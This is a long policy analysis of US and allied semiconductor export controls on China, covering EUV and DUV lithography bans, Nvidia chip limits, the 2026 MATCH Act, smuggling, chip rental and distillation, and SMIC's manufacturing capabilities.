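SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to deliver it. According to a 2020 Reuters investigation, American officials looked into blocking the sale, but the machine's American content was below the 25% that would have let them do so, so they lobbied the Dutch instead. The Dutch government didn't renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Chinese fabs could still buy every kind of DUV machine.

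The US stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei by extending the foreign direct product rule. In May 2019 it had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. This cut Huawei off from American chips and software, but TSMC's chips fell below the 25% threshold, so TSMC kept supplying them for more than a year. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments in September. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue, but TSMC easily found other customers for the capacity, and its revenue grew by about a quarter in 2021.

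The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nm and below. But most of the machines that make 14 nm chips can also make 7 nm ones, so the restriction left SMIC with much of the equipment it needed for 7 nm.

In October 2022 the US moved from named companies to the whole of China. It required licences for the most powerful AI chips, for equipment going to Chinese fabs that made advanced processors or memory, and for American citizens and residents who worked for those fabs. American engineers left within days. The chip limit used a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H100 this gives

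$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 and kept selling otherwise similar chips to China. A year later the US dropped the connection-speed condition, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400 but had very fast memory. It was good for running finished models but poor for training them.

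### Bringing the allies in, 2023–2024

The American rules of 2022 didn't stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from selling to the same Chinese fabs. In January 2023 the US, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Dutch began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. ASML could still deliver machines under licences it already had, but the Dutch partly revoked one of these at the end of the year.

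The Dutch rule exempted two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They align one exposure with another a little less accurately than newer models, but a fab can still use them to make advanced chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to these two models if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced Chinese fab. It said this would not apply to machines from a country with its own control on them. In September 2024 the Dutch introduced such a control, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licenses, though this made the machines no easier for a Chinese fab to get.

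Chinese chipmakers had plenty of warning, so they stocked up on machines. Almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024 went to China.

The December 2024 rules blocked exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Because the foreign direct product rule applied, they also covered memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The US also restricted exports of 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and exports to about 140 more organisations, many of them Chinese toolmakers. ChinaTalk reports that the US substantially updated its equipment controls every year from 2022 to 2024 but hasn't done so since.

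### Wide rules and quick reversals, 2025–2026

In November 2024, after a TSMC-made die turned up in a Huawei processor, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and TSMC stopped within days. A rule in January 2025 extended the restrictions to all foundries. They must now presume that any processor made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer ordered it or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. The presumption makes it harder for a front company to order AI chips as if they were ordinary processors.

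The AI diffusion rule, from the same month, was far broader. It divided the world into 18 close allies, which could buy almost as many AI chips as they liked, a group of countries under arms embargoes, including China, which could buy almost none, and everyone else. A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of 790 million by the end of 2027:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000\ \text{H100s}.$$

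With that many chips, a country would need more than nine months to match one of the largest training runs of 2025. Companies could avoid the limit by getting special approval for their data centres. The rule came closer to a worldwide cap on AI chips than any other government measure, though it set no limit for the US. President Biden issued it in his last week in office. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would repeal the rule and not enforce it.

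The US government has reversed its policy on particular chips even faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it couldn't sell. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory.

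The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. It now considers licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that American customers still have enough chips, and it can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells in the US. A laboratory in the US must also test the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when they enter the US, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

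| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then blocked, then licensed from that summer |
| H100 | 15,800 | Never allowed until January 2026, and now case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | The same, and the main subject of the new rule |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Normally refused |

The US also tightened its control over TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, which makes 16 nm and older chips. TSMC used to have standing permission to send American equipment there. At the end of 2025, the US replaced that permission with a one-year licence.

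### The MATCH Act

Congress has been moving in the opposite direction from Trump. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and push allies to adopt them. The bill had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors by the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

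CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes two gaps that the bill would close. Allied companies can still sell Chinese buyers older lithography machines capable of making AI chips, and they can still service machines already in China. Another motive is fairness to American toolmakers, which can't service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Servicing in China provides as much as a quarter of some companies' income, according to ChinaTalk.

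The original House bill, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would have worked like this:

1. Within 60 days, American officials would list the equipment that China couldn't make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list had to include every immersion DUV machine, however accurate.
2. Allies that made such equipment would have 150 days to stop selling it to China. They would also have to stop supplying and servicing advanced Chinese fabs. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.
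3. If an ally still hadn't acted, the US would impose the same restrictions on that country's exports itself.
4. If the ally adopted its own controls later, the US could lift the restrictions.

For the third step, the bill treated a foreign machine as subject to American law if it contained any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. An ASML immersion machine would meet either test. The ban on sales exempted existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as TSMC's in Nanjing.

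The deadline would have left Chinese fabs time to stockpile. At its planned 2027 rate of 170 a year, ASML could make about 110 immersion machines in 240 days, the longest deadline the bill allowed. Chinese fabs would gain 22 machines before the deadline if a fifth went to China, or 55 if half did, as in early 2024. The Dutch government could refuse the export licences in the meantime, but it might not want to while it was trying to stop the bill.

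Lawmakers soon dropped some of the bill's restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but they kept the countrywide one on immersion machines, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, a Reuters story. In July, senators planned to add it and two bills about AI chips to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

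The Dutch government has fought the bill while otherwise staying close to Washington. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, the same week Dutch officials were lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. That is probably close to ASML's total annual sales in China.

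The Dutch position hardened in November. The government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might no longer be able to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission against the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that if the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

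Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, backed the Dutch. He called Europe's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", Euronews reported. Controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed", as the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) put it. His claim about leakage doesn't really answer the Americans, who complain mainly about sales and servicing that Dutch law allows. Even perfectly enforced European controls wouldn't necessarily stop those.

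A 1996 EU law can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions. If the EU extended it to the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law. Something similar happened in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave up within months. ChinaTalk cites this episode but expects less trouble this time, because the US has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the sales matter more to particular companies than to national security. Reagan also lacked the leverage the US has over ASML, a monopoly supplier with a light-source factory in California.

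On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip bills to the defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval needed from the leaders involved. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington for two days of talks.

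The defence bill text that a senior House Republican released that same day did include the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within the week. It quoted Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that lawmakers had softened the act but it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. As of 8 December neither chamber had voted on this text, so the MATCH Act was not law and could still change.

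If the bill passes, a president could no longer promise China relief from the controls without Congress, which would make it harder to trade that relief for a joint halt. ChinaTalk thinks the bill could help American negotiators, who could blame Congress for the controls and so avoid retaliation. It cites a 1974 trade law that denied the Soviet Union normal tariffs, and says there was little reaction because Congress was responsible, but the Soviet Union cancelled its trade agreement with the US within weeks. ChinaTalk also calls the controls nearly permanent once enacted, though the bill as introduced would have expired after five years.

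### Servicing, spare parts and remote shutdown

Export controls usually apply when a machine crosses a border, but China has already bought hundreds of immersion lithography machines. The most powerful measure left may be to stop maintaining them.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and find faults. The laser in an immersion machine, for example, fires up to 6,000 pulses a second, and its main chambers wear out after some tens of billions of pulses. If it fires at that rate half the time, it fires about 95 billion pulses a year, so the fab has to replace the chambers roughly once a year or more.

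Some experts think all of the machines would stop within a year without this support, ChinaTalk reports, and CNAS says experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography machines running. But most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and they would stay when their employers left. The Chinese company RSLaser makes light sources, and unauthorised suppliers copy other parts. Fabs could also strip some machines to repair the rest. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying in this way for more than forty years after the US stopped supplying parts in 1979.

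A lithography machine needs far more precision than a fighter, though, because it has to place patterns within a few nanometres of one another thousands of times a day. A poorly maintained machine would probably keep working but ruin more wafers. If a service ban cut machines' running time by a third and the share of good dies from 20% to 15%, output of good dies would fall by half ($\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$). A partial drop like this seems more likely than a complete stop in the first year, and it would grow as parts ran out.

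The original MATCH Act defined servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. ChinaTalk found it unclear, however, whether Cymer, which ASML owns, or its Japanese rival Gigaphoton could still deliver replacement lasers. Much of the bill's effect on existing machines could depend on whether officials allow those deliveries. ChinaTalk expected the administration to enforce little more than the minimum.

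A remote shutdown would be much faster. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report was about EUV machines, which need regular updates from ASML. China has no EUV machines, and nobody has shown that ASML could remotely disable the DUV machines in Chinese fabs. The fabs could also disconnect those machines from outside networks, though they would lose remote support.

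Makers can sometimes remotely lock equipment they no longer possess. In 2022 a dealer in Ukraine remotely disabled John Deere farm machinery that Russian troops had stolen and taken to Chechnya. But that machinery was stolen, and the dealer wanted it locked. It isn't clear that Dutch export law lets the government order the shutdown of machines a customer bought legally. ASML would also resist, because its other customers would wonder whether their machines were next. Remote shutdown would be more useful for a joint halt if governments agreed on it beforehand and TSMC and other owners accepted it as a condition of sale.

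### Controls that stop at the border

Governments have been able to use the chokepoints when they wanted to. TSMC dropped one of its biggest customers within four months because of a US rule, and later stopped a whole class of orders after receiving a letter. A lapsed Dutch export licence kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. So the US and its allies can stop TSMC and ASML from supplying a named buyer, even if the buyer then looks for other ways to get the goods.

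No government has used these powers to limit AI training everywhere, and American export law couldn't limit training inside the US. It covers goods that leave the US or move between other countries. If TSMC makes a processor in Arizona and Nvidia delivers it to a data centre in Texas, nothing has been exported. The US government came closest to regulating domestic training with an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP but didn't limit them. Trump revoked it in January 2025. To limit American training, Congress would have to pass a new law, or Taiwan would have to stop supplying the US, its most important ally.

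Complying has also cost the companies fairly little. TSMC replaced Huawei's orders without much trouble, and ASML had more demand for EUV machines than it could meet. The Dutch government is now fighting hard over about a fifth of ASML's revenue. A worldwide halt to advanced chips would threaten most of both companies' revenue, so it would probably meet far stronger resistance from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments and from the American companies that buy the chips.

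A halt would also have to last. The diffusion rule lasted four months and never took full effect, and the H20 ban lasted about three months. The EUV ban has been in place since 2019, through several Dutch governments and three American presidential terms, but the countries that enforce it give up very little.

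## How restricted computing power still reaches China

The objection that others will continue assumes that they can get the chips. China is the best place to test that assumption, because the US has tried since 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, and Chinese companies have obtained many anyway. They have bought smuggled chips, used other companies to order chips from TSMC, stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, and rented chips abroad. They have also trained models on the outputs of American models, which saves computing power.

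### Smuggled chips

The newest estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Like ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it converts other chips into H100s by comparing their speed on 8-bit numbers, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s. The median amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. If they were all in one place, 660,000 H100s could match one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about three weeks, but many different owners hold the smuggled chips.

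Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discount claims that might be false. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators find, and used a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%. The true amount is ten times what they found if they find 10% of it, but only a quarter more if they find 80%. The second method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

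Both methods draw partly on the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April, and Megaspeed's missing chips may not be in China.

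Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Individual documents show far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data from 2023 to 2025. In a single seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June, Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth about as much as those 50 shipments combined, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Either public documents record a tiny part of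 the trade or the trade is much smaller than Epoch AI thinks. The customs mismatch makes the first explanation more likely.

Other estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling.

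*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives a seemingly higher figure of over a million intentionally downgraded Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022, but doesn't explain how analysts arrived at it. They may have counted legal sales. TechNode's *Nvidia may earn 12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) reported a forecast that Nvidia would sell China over a million of its downgraded H20s in 2024 alone, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also treats a million H20s as ordinary Nvidia shipments that year. Even if they had all been smuggled, a million H20s would equal only about 150,000 H100s, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed.

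Smuggling also depends on what buyers can get legally. CSIS reports that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the banned A100 and H100. When the US banned the H20 for three months in 2025, the Financial Times found that dealers sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had been adding roughly 50,000 a quarter. Some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, but the ban reduced China's supply of computing power by less than the amount of lost legal sales.

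### The agency that enforces the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces American export controls on goods from chips to chemicals. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million a year. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than twelve times that budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases that share a pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. Smugglers have also fooled inspectors who announced their visits. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for breaking sanctions and export controls.

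The law allows fines of up to twice the value of a sale, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. Actual fines can be much lower. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of illegal sales to Huawei (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*, June 2026). Bosch was not smuggling AI chips, but a fine that small relative to the sales would hardly deter someone who was. Suppose a dealer buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million, a 50% markup, which is the low end of what Epoch AI mentions. With a 25% chance of getting caught and a fine of half the purchase price, the expected fine is $12.5 million, compared with a profit of $50 million before any fine.

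Prison is a better deterrent, at least for people the US can arrest. Reselling the chips inside China isn't illegal there.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Four years later, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had apparently placed the order. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo and that Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

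Early estimates of how many TSMC dies Huawei obtained this way were far too low. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put the total at thousands of wafers, a small number compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. A year later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 2.9 million dies and said these had kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. Government officials told CSIS that the number was over 2 million. Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of the newer 910C also found TSMC dies, along with Korean memory.

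*The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the figure at 2 million chips, which is too high because each 910C needs two dies and about a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging. If Huawei used all the dies for 910Cs, 2 million dies would yield 750,000 working processors, and 2.9 million would yield about 1.1 million. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C runs models at about 60% of the speed of an H100. On that basis, the dies were equivalent to between 450,000 and 650,000 H100s, although DeepSeek considered the processors unattractive for training. This one failure may therefore have given China almost as much computing power as all the smuggling of finished chips. Epoch AI presumably counts Huawei's processors as domestic production, in which case well over a third of China's computing power came from breaches of the controls.

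TSMC could easily have overlooked the orders if it judged them by size alone. The dies are somewhat smaller than the H100's, and at about 60 good dies per wafer, 2.9 million need nearly 50,000 wafers, about two weeks' work for one of TSMC's largest sites. In November 2026 the US said chip factories could no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including makers of phone and car chips (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The new rule may have been badly needed, since Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies.

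### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies have often had months to buy chips before a ban. In the year that the A800 and H800 were legal, Nvidia sold China more than $9 billion worth of chips of all kinds. Chinese buyers then spent nearly $18 billion on H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others were waiting for 1.3 million H20s, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

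The US announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. That is enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. China's total stock of 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's stock of foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and its stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

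If governments announced a worldwide limit on chip production a year ahead, AI companies in every country, not just China, would buy all the chips they could before it took effect, which would partly defeat the limit.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can send its data and software to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without owning chips or bringing them into China. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* explained in August that this was mostly legal, because American export rules covered the movement of goods. A company could still break the law if it was on a US blacklist or hid its identity. Many Chinese developers trained models abroad and ran them in China, because weaker chips were good enough for running them.

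The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Patel and colleagues say ByteDance trained its Seed models in the US. Some Chinese companies may also get American chips by owning the company that buys them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

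Rental is much harder to count than smuggling. Data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor had contracts for less than 400 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and more than 2.3 gigawatts by this year, but they serve customers from many countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That is only an upper limit, but if Chinese companies rented a tenth of them, that would be 900,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

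A single deal can be large enough for frontier training. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a $2.5 billion deal in Malaysia. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that amount buys about 140,000 H100-equivalents, which could supply as much computing power as one of the largest training runs of 2025 used in a little over three months of operation.

Washington began to act only this year. In August it started mapping these rentals after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By early November Chinese developers were hurrying to rent more before the rules changed (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*). Within days, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported a new American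 rule limiting them. The countries facing tighter restrictions are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand (CNA, 2026, *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*). It is too early to tell how well the rule works.

Rental is in one respect the least worrying way for China to get computing power, because a data centre in Johor can cut off a customer in minutes, while a smuggled chip is beyond the reach of the US and its allies. But the operator has to know who the customer really is. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and nobody can tell which from the chip's location.

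### Training on American models' answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the experiments, including the failed ones.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it was looking into signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, partly because DeepSeek's early models often said they were ChatGPT. A model could also pick up that habit from the many ChatGPT answers on the internet, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic gave more specific evidence in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. He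 also said that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand to train its models.

Distillation makes up for some of China's shortage of chips, as Chhabra told the Senate, but it doesn't replace them. Moonshot still needed a large cluster to train Kimi K3. Distillation also works better for catching up than for taking the lead, because it trains a new model on the answers of one that already exists.

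### What a production stop would end

Current controls try to stop particular buyers, so TSMC and Nvidia have to find out who each customer really is. If TSMC stopped making AI chips for everyone, there would be no new chips for front companies to order or smugglers to divert. Smugglers could still divert some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, and they would be more tempted to because chips would be scarcer and more expensive. If 1% of those chips leaked into China each year, the country would gain about 200,000 H100-equivalents a year.

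| Channel | Estimated size | After TSMC stopped making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Only existing chips could leak |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | 2 to 2.9 million dies | No new dies from TSMC |
| Early buying | 220,000 H100-equivalents in H20s, plus other chips and 13 million memory stacks | China would keep its stocks but couldn't refill them from TSMC |
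| Rental abroad | No reliable total | Existing data centres could go on renting |
| Distillation | No reliable total | Continues as long as companies offer stronger models |

A halt to chip production wouldn't directly affect rental or distillation, so governments would also have to restrict the use of existing data centres. If American companies stopped training but kept selling access to their current models, Chinese developers could keep copying those models until they caught up.

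### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's early 2026 estimate of a seven-month gap may already be out of date. Wallstreetcn reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in several tests and beat them in some. But American companies use new models internally before releasing them, so comparisons of public models can make the gap look smaller than it is.

Seven months is less than the difference in chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2. If the size of frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, close to the recent trend, and nothing but computing power matters, a country with 7.2 times less of it should trail by

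$$12 \times \frac{\ln 7.2}{\ln 5} \approx 15\ \text{months}.$$

This is crude, because a national total doesn't show how large a country's biggest training run is. But something has probably made up for part of the shortage. Kratsios blames distillation and rented chips. The Chinese foreign ministry replied by crediting China's drive for self-reliance and its openness to cooperation. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the controls pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. CSIS objects that American companies were pursuing efficiency too, and that DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with it before the controls. Ideas also spread through published papers and conversations between researchers. All of these probably helped, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

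A small gap also doesn't show that the controls failed. Without them, China might have led, trailed by two months, or trailed by the same seven months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. In early 2025 his company had to stop accepting new users for a time. CSIS thinks it had run short of computing power, although DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Patel and colleagues add that DeepSeek served its R1 model slowly to save chips. So the controls may have limited how many people Chinese companies could serve more than they limited how good their best model was.

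The gap is also a poor guide to how fast Chinese developers would improve if American ones paused. It has held steady at seven months, which means that the Chinese have been improving about as fast as the Americans, but they have done so while renting American chips, smuggling in new ones and learning from newer American models. A joint halt to chip production and frontier training would remove much of that help, but an American pause that did not change chip sales or rentals would remove only the newer models.

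## Whether China can replace TSMC and ASML

Chinese developers who lost their smuggled and rented chips would have to rely on chips from Chinese fabs. Huawei designs more of these than anyone else. SMIC makes most of the processors, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them. These companies can't match Nvidia, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, which is usually what analysts mean when they say China is years behind. But one very large training run needs far fewer chips than a competitive chip industry makes, and it could produce a dangerous model.

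### How SMIC makes advanced chips

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the latest version of its 7 nm process. It appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it denser than SMIC's earlier processes but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC produced it with some Chinese tools and with equipment it had bought before 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

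Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out part of SMIC's method by cutting the chip open and measuring its layers. SMIC's transistors sit on thin upright ridges of silicon that repeat about every 32 nanometres, much too close for an immersion DUV machine to print directly. SMIC apparently prints lines every 128 nanometres and then doubles their number twice with the side-wall method, which gives a spacing of $128/4 = 32$ nanometres.

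The closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nanometres, slightly tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's newest processors. Ahmad and Wagner admit that this comparison is cherry-picked. N+3's overall density only matches that of N6, an improved 7 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020, and SMIC needs much more effort to achieve it.

SMIC's chips also use more electricity for the same work. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better designs. In data centres, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that a system of 384 Huawei processors draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. The Huawei system also does about 1.7 times as many calculations,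 so each one takes a little over twice the electricity. China is adding power stations so fast that it can probably supply the extra power.

Production is slow too. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors takes about eight months to make, compared with about three months using similar TSMC processes.

Yield is harder to judge, because SMIC doesn't publish it. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of working dies is roughly

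$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, 18% would work at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400. Those last two sizes are the ones Huawei has used. Its 910C processor has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield.

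In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data centre AI chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. But Huawei was already starting to mass-produce a version of the 950, which Epoch AI believes SMIC makes on N+3. The prediction may still be right about very large dies, or about profit, but a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for many defective ones.

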